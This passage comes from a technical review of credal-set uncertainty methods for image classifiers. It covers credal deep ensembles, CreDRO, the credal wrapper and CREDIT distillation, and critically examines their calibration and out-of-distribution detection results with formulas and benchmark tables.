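| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

CreNets therefore replace each bound with the most extreme value that some vector in the set reaches:

$$U_k^*=\min\Bigl(U_k,\ 1-\sum_{j\neq k}L_j\Bigr), \qquad L_k^*=\max\Bigl(L_k,\ 1-\sum_{j\neq k}U_j\Bigr).$$

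A credal deep ensemble trains five CreNets from different random starts and averages their reachable lower bounds and their reachable upper bounds. Wang and colleagues chose averaging to remove the effect of the random starts, but averaging also removes the members' disagreement. Suppose one member gives heads an interval from 0.10 to 0.15 and another gives it an interval from 0.85 to 0.90. The averaged interval runs from 0.475 to 0.525, with an entropy difference of 0.002 bits. An ordinary ensemble with members at 0.125 and 0.875 would have a mutual information of 0.46 bits. The width of a credal deep ensemble's interval therefore comes almost entirely from the half-widths each member learned.

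The interval softmax comes from *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. They made every weight in the network an interval, used interval arithmetic to carry the ranges through each layer, and trained on a single vector from inside the resulting set. In OOD detection with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, five CreINNs had an AUROC of 0.791 for epistemic uncertainty, against 0.783 for ten ordinary networks. In selective prediction on chest X-rays, the ordinary ensemble's epistemic score did better. The study did not measure ECE. A CreINN took more than four times as long to run as an ordinary network, whereas a CreNet takes about 4% longer because it changes just the last layer.

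### A loss for each bound

CreNets train the two bounds differently. For a batch of $n$ images, with $L^{(i)}$ and $U^{(i)}$ for the bounds of image $i$'s true class, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log U^{(i)}\;+\;\frac{1}{\delta n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hardest }\delta n}-\log L^{(i)}.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, applied to the upper bound. The second applies cross-entropy to the lower bound, but only for the fraction $\delta$ of the batch where that loss is highest; the main setting is $\delta=0.5$. This is a simple form of distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss over a range of possible future datasets. Wang and colleagues reason that ordinary training is optimistic because it assumes future images will resemble the training images, while training on hard images prepares the model for a less favourable mix. The gap between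 the bounds should then reflect how different future data might be.

It is not clear that the loss produces such a gap. With the midpoints held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's half-width is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{1-L}{\delta}-(1-U)\ \text{ for a hard image}, \qquad -(1-U)\ \text{ for any other.}$$

The first expression is positive whenever $\delta$ is below 1, so training narrows the interval on hard images. The second is negative, so training widens the interval on easy images, but much more weakly. For a hard image with bounds of 0.3 and 0.5, the derivative is 0.9, while for an easy one with bounds of 0.95 and 0.97, it is −0.03. If $\delta$ were 1, every image would count as hard and every interval would shrink, which agrees with the 2024 paper's finding that the bounds then collapse to single values.

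Intervals can still be wider on hard images, because the same half-width shifts a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. In a two-class problem, a logit half-width of 0.5 gives an interval from 0.38 to 0.62 around a probability of 0.5, but only from 0.984 to 0.994 around 0.99. This extra width adds no information beyond the top probability of a softmax network. For the intervals to reflect ignorance as well, the half-widths would have to be larger on unfamiliar images, which the loss does not directly encourage.

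Changing $\delta$ also affects the size of the uncertainty much more than how inputs rank by uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues raised $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.97, the average entropy difference fell from 0.36 to 0.02 bits on CIFAR-10 and from 1.50 to 0.10 bits on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs used as out-of-distribution images. The AUROC for distinguishing the two datasets rose only from 0.883 to 0.892. The developer therefore sets the amount of uncertainty by choosing $\delta$, much as with the penalty weight in an evidential network.

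### ECE from the lower and the upper bound

ECE needs one confidence for each prediction, so Wang and colleagues calculated ECE in two ways, which they call a compromise. The first predicts the class with the highest reachable lower bound and uses that bound as the confidence. The second does the same with the upper bounds. Both gave almost the same accuracy, so the table lists only the accuracy for the lower bound. The first three rows are for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

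| Data and network | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, credal | ECE, deep ensemble | ECE, credal lower bound | ECE, credal upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 0.0131 | 0.0092 | 0.0108 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 0.0392 | 0.0366 | 0.0268 |
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 78.4% | 0.2415 | 0.5930 | 0.1685 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 85.5% | 87.9% | 0.0815 | 0.0203 | 0.0611 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 90.4% | 93.6% | 0.0181 | 0.0107 | 0.0104 |

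On ImageNet, the credal ensemble is much worse calibrated than the deep ensemble when calibration is measured with the lower probability bound, but better calibrated when it is measured with the upper bound, using the same networks and images. The paper attributes the high calibration error to the lower bound being conservative. That is reasonable, but the low error may then be due just as much to the upper bound's higher confidence values.

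The deep ensemble's ECE on ImageNet was 0.2415. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above one minus the accuracy, or 0.221 for this ensemble, so it must have been underconfident on some images, and probably on most. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.54. For an underconfident network, using the upper bound of an interval as the confidence can reduce ECE simply because the upper bound is higher.

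The credal ensemble's average confidence was about 0.19 at the lower bound, if the error had the same direction in every bin. At the upper bound it was either 0.62 or 0.95, since both would give an ECE of 0.1685. Using the middle of the interval as the confidence would give an ECE of at least 0.38 if the upper bound was 0.62, which is worse than the deep ensemble, and at least 0.21 if it was 0.95, which is better. If the average upper bound was 0.62, the true frequency of 0.79 lay above the whole average interval.

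With VGG16, by contrast, the lower bound has the smaller ECE, as one would expect if the network was overconfident. Choosing a bound thus works somewhat like choosing a temperature, and a tester who picks the better bound after seeing the test results has in effect tuned the confidence on the test set. Wang and colleagues do not report temperature scaling for either kind of ensemble. A temperature fitted on held-out images could have corrected much of the deep ensemble's underconfidence on ImageNet.

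The choice of bound matters less on smaller images, since both bounds gave a lower ECE than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the improvement is less than half a percentage point, and on CIFAR-100 the lower bound's improvement is about the size of the variation between runs. The 15 runs were also not independent, because each ensemble drew five networks from the same pool of 15. Low ECE at both bounds also requires narrow intervals, because the average confidence at each bound can differ from the accuracy by no more than the ECE. On CIFAR-10, the average interval for the predicted class was therefore at most about 0.02 wide.

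Differences in training may also explain some of the improvement. On ImageNet, both kinds of network started from pretrained weights, but the ordinary networks were then trained for three passes through the data and the CreNets for five, at a learning rate ten times higher. For the vision transformers, the ordinary version was trained for 25 passes and the credal version for 40. The new last layer needs more training, as the paper notes, but the ordinary networks might also have improved with more. The paper reports no log loss or Brier score that would show whether the credal predictions were better overall.

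### Foreign images and robustly trained baselines

The main evidence for credal deep ensembles comes from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The main comparison used mutual information for the deep ensemble and the entropy difference for the credal ensemble, so both the network and the score changed. The appendix of the 2024 paper helps to separate the two effects by also comparing total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the average prediction for an ordinary ensemble and the highest entropy in the set for a credal one. It also adds deep ensembles whose members trained only on the hardest half of each batch.

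The table gives AUROC for ResNet-50 networks. "Robust" marks the ensembles trained on the hardest half. ImageNet-O contains images from outside the ImageNet classes.

| Familiar and foreign images | Deep ensemble, epistemic | Robust, epistemic | Credal, epistemic | Deep ensemble, total | Robust, total | Credal, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.966 | 0.948 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
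| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.869 | 0.846 | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.808 | 0.770 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.650 | not tested | 0.678 | 0.502 | not tested | 0.676 |

With epistemic scores, the credal ensemble leads the deep ensemble by seven points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With total uncertainty, the lead is less than one point, because the deep ensemble's total uncertainty detects foreign images much better than its mutual information does. If each method uses its better score, the credal ensemble leads by between 0.2 and 2.8 points across the five tasks. A developer who only wants to detect foreign images could therefore get much of the benefit from a deep ensemble by using a different score.

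The robust ensembles did worse than the credal ones on every task, so training only on hard images does not explain the result. They were also less accurate than ordinary ensembles, at 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on CIFAR-100, with ECEs of 0.0159 and 0.0372. But this baseline gives the easier half of each batch no weight, while the CreNet loss still counts those images through the upper bound. A closer control would train an ordinary softmax network on both terms of the loss, with its single probability in place of both bounds. Until that is tested, the gain could still be due to the extra weight on hard images and not to the intervals.

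The appendix also compares the credal ensemble with Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout, using smaller CIFAR-10 inputs. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the credal ensemble's epistemic scores gave an AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.742 for the best dropout network and about 0.70 for the two Bayesian networks. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that credal deep ensembles improve OOD detection and perform comparably on familiar data. That conclusion is more modest than the 2024 paper's claim of better calibration, and it fits the figures better.

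### CreDRO varies the training and builds the set afterwards

The successor, CreDRO, still trains on hard images but drops the interval outputs. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train ordinary softmax networks and give each one a different $\delta$, spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1. With five members and batches of 128 images, the members train on the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images of each batch, so the last member trains as usual. At prediction time, CreDRO draws a box credal set around the members' predictions. Disagreement between members widens this box, whereas the earlier method hid disagreement by averaging intervals.

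Wang and colleagues measured calibration on the plain average of the members' probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.0038, against 0.0051 for a deep ensemble, and accuracy was 96.4% against 95.7%. This average doesn't use the credal set, so an ensemble with the same robust training and no credal set would have the same ECE. The gain therefore comes from the training. It is small, at 0.13 percentage points over three runs. Wang and colleagues don't report temperature scaling here either.

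Ordinary training keeps raising confidence on images that the network already classifies correctly, and leaving out the easiest images may reduce this effect. However, robust training raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 experiments. Its effect on accuracy was also inconsistent. The CreDRO member that trained only on the hardest half of each batch reached 95.4%, above the 94.3% average for ordinary members, while in 2024 the same restriction lowered accuracy by about two points. The later study used a smaller network and 200 passes through the data, so the benefit may depend on the training setup.

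Comparing 20-member ensembles shows how much the training and the credal set each contribute to OOD detection. All the ensembles were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROC.

| Foreign images | Deep ensemble, mutual information | CreDRO members, mutual information | CreDRO members, entropy difference of box | Credal deep ensemble, entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.943 |
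| Places365 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.927 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.884 |

Robust training adds about 1 point on each task, and replacing mutual information with the entropy difference of the box adds another 1 to 2.5 points. The set helps here, unlike in the ECE comparison. The older credal deep ensemble beats the plain deep ensemble on three tasks but falls slightly behind on ImageNet and on SVHN, where it led by seven points in the 2024 paper.

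Training on high-loss images carries a risk, because many of them could have wrong labels. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving 20% of the training images random labels. CreDRO's members still averaged 84.7% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 84.4% for ordinary members.

*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), from the same group, compresses a deep ensemble into a single network with interval outputs. The paper lists matching the original ensemble's calibration as a goal for future work, so adding intervals had not achieved it.

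### Narrow intervals and the Camelyon17 failure

The CreDRO paper also contains the most serious evidence against credal deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, a credal deep ensemble's intervals had an average width of 0.0009 across all ten classes, compared with 0.018 for CreDRO and 0.021 for a box drawn around the predictions of an ordinary deep ensemble. The credal deep ensemble thus expressed much less uncertainty than ordinary networks did through differences in their random starts alone.

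On CIFAR-100, its intervals were about ten times narrower than CreDRO's. This made it hard to find the highest and lowest entropy numerically, so Wang and colleagues left the method out of that comparison.

Implementation could account for part of this. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that the original code existed only in TensorFlow, so another group rewrote it for later comparisons. The CIFAR-10 widths come from that version. But that group also found the problem in its own tests in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), where CreNet's output was close to a single point and had low coverage. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), two of whom had worked on the original method, compared three-member credal and softmax ensembles on MNIST. Both reached 97.7% accuracy. To cover a probability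 of 95%, the credal ensemble needed an average of 1.163 labels per image and the softmax ensemble 1.157.

Longer training is a likely cause of the narrow intervals. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, $1-U$ is close to zero on the easy images, and training almost stops widening their intervals. The 2024 ImageNet networks, whose intervals were wide, had only five passes to adjust their half-widths, while the networks whose intervals collapsed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had 200. If this explanation is right, the width reflects when training stopped as well as the network's epistemic uncertainty, much as in evidential regression.

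The credal deep ensemble's clearest practical failure was on Camelyon17, where the task is to recognize tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue. Wang and colleagues trained on about 383,000 image tiles from three clinics and tested on about 256,000 tiles from two others, which used different scanners. The robust loss was meant to prepare the model for this kind of change. In selective prediction, CreDRO's accuracy rose as more of the uncertain tiles were left out, but the credal deep ensemble's fell. Its uncertainty was small overall and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If a clinic had sent the most uncertain tiles to a pathologist, the ensemble would have diagnosed the remaining tiles less accurately than a random selection.

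Four researchers worked on both the 2024 paper and the CreDRO paper. They knew the older method well, which makes a badly run baseline less likely, although a weak result for it also favours their new method. The loss may explain the failure, because it narrows intervals on hard images and widens them on easy ones. When the scanner changes and a network becomes confidently wrong, the top probability no longer compensates for these interval widths, and the widest intervals may fall on tiles that the network classifies correctly.

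## Credal sets built from an existing ensemble

The intervals of a credal deep ensemble can collapse because the network has to learn how wide they should be. In an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement between members already provides a width. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) turns that disagreement into a credal set without further training. The wrapper accepts any small set of probability vectors, whether from an ensemble or from repeated passes through a Bayesian network. It lowered ECE on corrupted images but raised it for deep ensembles on clean ones. Most of its advantage in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection disappears if the ordinary ensemble uses a better score.

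### From several predictions to a box and back to one

For each class, the wrapper takes the lowest and the highest probability that any member gives:

$$L_k=\min_n p_{n,k}, \qquad U_k=\max_n p_{n,k}.$$

These bounds define a box credal set. Each bound is attained by at least one ensemble member, so the wrapper doesn't need the step that CreNets use to repair unreachable bounds.

To predict a class, the wrapper reduces the box to one vector, the intersection probability, which Cuzzolin (2022) analyses in *The intersection probability*. It is the only probability vector that places every class at the same fraction $\alpha$ of its interval:

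$$p_k^*=L_k+\alpha\,(U_k-L_k), \qquad \alpha=\frac{1-\sum_k L_k}{\sum_k (U_k-L_k)}.$$

Wang and colleagues give the example of three weather forecasters who disagree.

| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Forecaster B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Forecaster C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Highest | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
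| Average | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.367 | 1 |
| Intersection probability | 0.325 | 0.2875 | 0.3875 | 1 |

Here $\alpha = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. Taking the midpoint of each interval would not work, because the midpoints sum to 1.2.

The box also contains vectors that no weighted average of the forecasters could produce, such as (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). An average that gives rain 0.1 would have to put all its weight on forecaster B, who gives sun only 0.2. Wang and colleagues accept this extra caution because they think finding the smaller set, which contains only the weighted averages, would take too much computation with many classes.

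The argument for preferring the intersection probability to the plain average, that the average ignores the bounds, seems weak. The average also lies within the bounds, and it uses every member's prediction, while the intersection probability depends only on the highest and lowest predictions for each class. Suppose there are ten classes, and four members give one class a probability of 0.991 and each of the others 0.001. A fifth member gives every class 0.1. The average for the favoured class is 0.81, but the intersection probability is 0.55. With 24 confident members instead of four, the average rises to 0.96 and the intersection probability is still 0.55.

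In this example, the intersection probability lowers confidence where members disagree, and it never changes the prediction where they agree. Confidence drops further as more samples widen the bounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the number of samples grew without limit, and the samples came from a distribution covering the whole triangle, the intersection probability would approach equal probabilities for all classes, whatever the average was.

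### ECE on clean and corrupted images

Wang and colleagues measured ECE on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to those images at five levels of intensity. The table compares the ECE of the average with that of the intersection probability for sets of five predictions, over 15 runs. The columns for corrupted images show averages over all kinds and levels of corruption.

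| Predictions from | Clean, average | Clean, intersection | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, VGG16 | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.314 | 0.200 |
| Deep ensemble, ResNet-18 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.304 | 0.224 |
| Bayesian network, VGG16 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.470 | 0.416 |
| Bayesian network, ResNet-18 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.498 | 0.460 |

The published paper shows the results for individual corruption levels only as curves, but Wang and colleagues report that the intersection probability had consistently lower ECE on the corrupted images. They found the same for deep ensembles of three larger networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer) on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The tables give clean-data ECE only for CIFAR-10.

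The paper describes the two predictions as comparable on clean images, but for the VGG16 ensemble the intersection probability more than doubled the ECE. Lower confidence would explain the whole pattern. The VGG16 ensemble classified only 25% of the corrupted images correctly, so an ECE of 0.314 suggests an average confidence of about 0.56, and almost anything that lowers confidence would help. On clean images the ensemble was already close to calibrated, and the same reduction in confidence probably made it underconfident. The Bayesian networks had more room to improve on clean images, especially with many samples. With 1,000 samples from the Bayesian ResNet-18, the intersection probability reduced clean ECE from 0.057 to 0.034, a much larger improvement than with five samples.

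The gain on corrupted images is still useful, and it is not just an artifact of binning, since Wang and colleagues also found lower log loss there. A temperature fitted on clean images would barely change an ensemble whose clean ECE is 0.015, whereas the wrapper should lower confidence more on corrupted images if members disagree more about them. However, the comparison includes neither a temperature-scaled ensemble nor a method like JUCAL, which uses held-out data to decide how much the disagreement should count. The wrapper uses a fixed formula instead, which lowers confidence too much for deep ensembles on clean images.

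The only competitor from the evidential family was ensemble distribution distillation, which trains a single network to output a Dirichlet that matches an ensemble's predictions. On corrupted images, its ECE was 0.122 with VGG16, better than the wrapper's 0.200, and 0.276 with ResNet-18, worse than the wrapper's 0.224. It was also sensitive to the training schedule. Its clean accuracy with VGG16 fell from 91% to 57% with the simple schedule that the other networks used.

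### The OOD gain depends on the ordinary score

For OOD detection, the wrapper's epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the box. Wang and colleagues compare it with the ensemble's mutual information. In an appendix, they also compare the two methods' measures of total uncertainty, which are the highest entropy in the box for the wrapper and the entropy of the average prediction for the ensemble. The table gives AUROC for ensembles of five.

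| Network | Familiar and foreign images | Mutual information | Entropy of average | Entropy difference of box | Highest entropy in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.896 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.738 | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.815 |
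| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.657 | 0.502 | 0.662 | 0.549 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.811 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN with ResNet-50, the wrapper's entropy difference beats mutual information by four points, but the plain entropy of the averaged prediction, which needs no credal set, beats both. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, however, the entropy difference beats plain entropy by 1.7 points. On ImageNet-O, plain entropy is no better than guessing, while the entropy difference reaches 0.662, only slightly above the 0.657 for mutual information.

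In the 17 such comparisons for deep ensembles in the paper's tables, the entropy difference beat mutual information every time and plain entropy 13 times. With ImageNet-O excluded, its average lead was 2.3 points over mutual information but only 0.3 over plain entropy. For Bayesian networks with five samples, plain entropy beat the entropy difference in five of eight comparisons. The highest entropy in the box beat plain entropy in all of these comparisons. Its average lead for deep ensembles was about three quarters of a point, again without ImageNet-O.

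Wang and colleagues argue that the wrapper can save computation because five wrapped members detect out-of-distribution images better than 25 ordinary ones. In tests separating CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, the entropy difference of five wrapped members had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.913 for the mutual information of 25 ordinary members. But the plain entropy of three members reached 0.943.

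Another of their experiments suggests why the entropy difference does better than mutual information. They replaced one of the five predictions for each image with a vector that assigns probability 1 to a single class. Although this should damage an ensemble, the AUROC of the entropy difference against SVHN rose from 0.938 to 0.949. With such a vector in the box, the lowest entropy is zero, so the entropy difference equals the highest entropy, which measures total uncertainty. (The highest entropy scored 0.952 in this test; the small gap is probably due to the numerical solver.) Confident members have a similar effect in ordinary ensembles. Part of the wrapper's gain therefore seems to come from adding aleatoric uncertainty to the score, not from measuring ignorance better.

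*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) relays a more basic objection to this kind of test, which is that ensembles and Bayesian networks express uncertainty about an input's label, not about whether the input comes from a foreign source. If so, a good OOD score would be weak evidence that a model estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

### Two other ways to measure disagreement

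The wrapper does not have to use the entropy difference. The generalized Hartley measure asks how many classes the box leaves undecided. It starts from the lowest probability that the box allows for a group of classes $B$:

$$\nu(B)=\max\Bigl(\sum_{k\in B}L_k,\ 1-\sum_{k\notin B}U_k\Bigr).$$

From these values it calculates how much probability belongs to each group $A$ without belonging to any smaller group inside it, and weights that amount by the logarithm of the group's size:

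$$m(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A\setminus B|}\,\nu(B), \qquad \text{GH}=\sum_{A} m(A)\log_2|A|.$$

In the weather example, the single classes receive 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs "rainy or sunny" and "rainy or cloudy" receive 0.1 each, and the set of all three classes receives 0.4. The measure is $0.2\times 1+0.4\times\log_2 3=0.83$ bits, out of a possible 1.58. With two classes, it equals the width of the probability interval.

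The Wasserstein measure needs no credal set. It finds the probability vector $q$ that is closest to all members together and adds up their distances from it:

$$W=\tfrac12\,\min_q\sum_m\sum_k|p_{m,k}-q_k|.$$

The following table compares four scores for ensembles of five members and two classes.

| Members' probability of heads | Mutual information | Wasserstein | Entropy difference | Generalized Hartley |
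|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9, one at 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Four at 0.7, one at 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Three at 0.7, two at 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

The Wasserstein measure doubles when another member joins the minority, but the scores based on the box do not change. The entropy difference also depends on where the interval lies, so it can reverse the ranking. A network that abstained on the inputs with the highest entropy difference would skip the easy case at the top of the table, where the members nearly agree, and make predictions for the two harder ones.

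### Sets and distributions from identical predictions

The wrapper experiments changed the representation and the score together. The 2026 comparative study by Wang and colleagues keeps the networks fixed and separates the two changes. It compares a distribution that gives each member's prediction equal weight with a credal set, which is the same box the wrapper uses.

The experiments used six model families: deep ensembles, three kinds of ensemble that reduce computation by sharing it between members, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network. Each was trained ten times per setting. The measures tested on the distribution were mutual information, the Wasserstein measure and label-wise variance, which replaces entropy in the mutual information formula with a sum of $p_k(1-p_k)$. Those tested on the box were the entropy difference, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision,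 which is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes.

The conference abstract covers eight benchmarks, and the fuller version covers 14. The table shows results for five of them, averaged over the six model families. The first results column gives the area under the accuracy curve for selective prediction on Camelyon17 tissue images from unfamiliar scanners. The other four give AUROC for OOD detection, two for networks trained on photographs of ships and two for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

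| Score | Selective prediction, Camelyon17 | Ships, other collections | Ships, corrupted images | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.964 | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Entropy difference | 0.961 | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
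| Generalized Hartley | 0.968 | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

The Wasserstein measure, which uses the distribution, ranked highest in statistical tests on all four main selective prediction benchmarks. The generalized Hartley measure, which uses the box, did best on all four main OOD tasks. In selective prediction, the best and worst scores differed by at most 0.7 points, partly because all six measures rank the errors of the same accurate classifier.

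The choice of score mattered more than the choice of representation. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein measure added five points without any credal set. Switching from that to the box with the generalized Hartley measure added just over one more point. On the ship images, the wrapper with its usual entropy difference did worse than mutual information.

The entropy difference did well in a few settings. It had the best AUROC when networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, were tested with CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, scoring 0.931 against 0.917 for generalized Hartley. It also beat generalized Hartley in the original wrapper experiments, by 0.920 to 0.904 for VGG16 ensembles on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Generalized Hartley did better on the same pair of datasets in the 2026 experiments, so the best measure also depends on the networks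 and their training.

Other evidence supports the entropy difference's low ranking in selective prediction. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) tested credal scores on 59 datasets with at most ten classes. The average area under the accuracy curve was 0.795 for the entropy difference and 0.871 for generalized Hartley. The paper's own epistemic score, half the largest distance between any two members' predictions, reached 0.868 and took 0.004 seconds per test set, compared with about nine seconds for generalized Hartley. It also remains easy to compute with many classes, whereas the computation for generalized Hartley grows as $3^K$ for $K$ classes. But because it depends on the most extreme predictions, a single badly calibrated member can distort it.

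In the same experiments, the lowest entropy in the set, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, reached 0.892, higher than every epistemic score. This fits the concern that a score can do well in selective prediction by finding ambiguous inputs. The 2026 comparison tested only epistemic scores, so it doesn't show whether the best of them would beat the entropy of the averaged prediction, which did well against the wrapper.

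### Why the comparison leaves out Dirichlet models

Wang and colleagues excluded evidential networks because they know of no general way to turn the predictions of an arbitrary ensemble into a Dirichlet, or to translate between a Dirichlet and the other representations. Fitting a Dirichlet to five predictions, as Bootstrap Distillation does with 100, would assume a particular shape for the distribution, and any difference in the results could come from that assumption. Comparing the ensembles with a separately trained evidential network would bring back differences in accuracy and training. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the study's findings about distributions apply to ensembles and Bayesian networks, not to evidential networks.

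*probly* includes evidential networks in a less controlled comparison on ImageNet. In selective prediction, a single softmax network was hard to beat, and the methods that did beat it included both set-based and distribution-based ones. *probly* concludes that how the ensemble is built matters more for this task than how uncertainty is represented. Evidential deep learning and posterior networks did worse than the single network and were also among the worst methods at detecting images very unlike ImageNet.

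### Compressing the box into one network

The wrapper requires no extra training, but it still has to run every member. A five-member ResNet-50 ensemble took about 0.9 seconds per image on a single processor. Finding the highest and lowest entropy adds little time with ten classes but about a tenth of a second with 100. Wang and colleagues reduce the 100-class search to 11 milliseconds by merging all but the 19 most probable classes into one, but this lowers AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN by 0.3 points.

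*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* removes the larger cost by training one network, called CREDIT, to reproduce the wrapped ensemble's output. For $C$ classes, CREDIT has $2C+1$ outputs: the intersection probability of each class, the length of each interval and the fraction $\alpha$. These are enough to recover the box:

$$L_k=p_k^*-\alpha\,\Delta_k, \qquad U_k=p_k^*+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_k,$$

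where $\Delta_k$ is the length of the interval. The network cuts off any bound below 0 or above 1. The predicted vector always lies between the bounds, so the box is never empty. In the weather example, a probability of 0.325 for rain, a length of 0.6 and a fraction of 0.375 give back the interval from 0.1 to 0.7.

The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy between the ensemble's intersection probability and CREDIT's, the squared error in the lengths, and the squared error in $\alpha$. The ensemble supplies a target width for every training image, which avoids the main difficulty of credal deep ensembles. In the reported tests on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and corrupted images, CREDIT's uncertainty estimates were better than or comparable to those of several baselines, including other distilled networks. CREDIT also needed much less computation to run than an ensemble, but the developer still has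 to train the whole ensemble first.

CREDIT may also copy the wrapper's calibration problem. It learns the intersection probability, which raised the clean ECE of deep ensembles, and nothing in its loss corrects for that.

The size of CREDIT's intervals also depends on the temperature used in distillation. The developer can divide the ensemble's logits by a temperature to soften its predictions, and CREDIT then learns the interval lengths of the softened predictions. Suppose two ensemble members favour the same class in a two-class problem, with logit differences of 8 and 4. Their probabilities for that class are 0.9997 and 0.982, so the interval has a length of 0.018. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the length grows to 0.15. The published procedure applies the temperature to CREDIT's class probabilities during training but not to its interval lengths. If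 the developer removes the temperature at prediction time, the class probabilities sharpen again, but the intervals keep their softened lengths.

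## Random-set networks and credal evidential classifiers

CREDIT needs a trained ensemble to set the width of each interval. A random-set network is designed to get the width from ordinary labels instead, by learning how much probability belongs to groups of classes such as "cat or dog". Credal evidential classifiers again use several networks, or one network and a reference model, but with evidential networks as the members.

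### Probability for a group of classes

A belief function divides one unit of probability, called mass, among sets of classes. Suppose the mass is 0.5 for {cat}, 0.1 for {fox} and 0.4 for {cat, dog}. The 0.4 supports "cat or dog" without favouring either animal. Adding up the mass that lies entirely inside a set $A$ gives the belief in $A$, which is its lower probability. Adding up all the mass that overlaps $A$ gives its upper probability:

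$$\text{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B).$$

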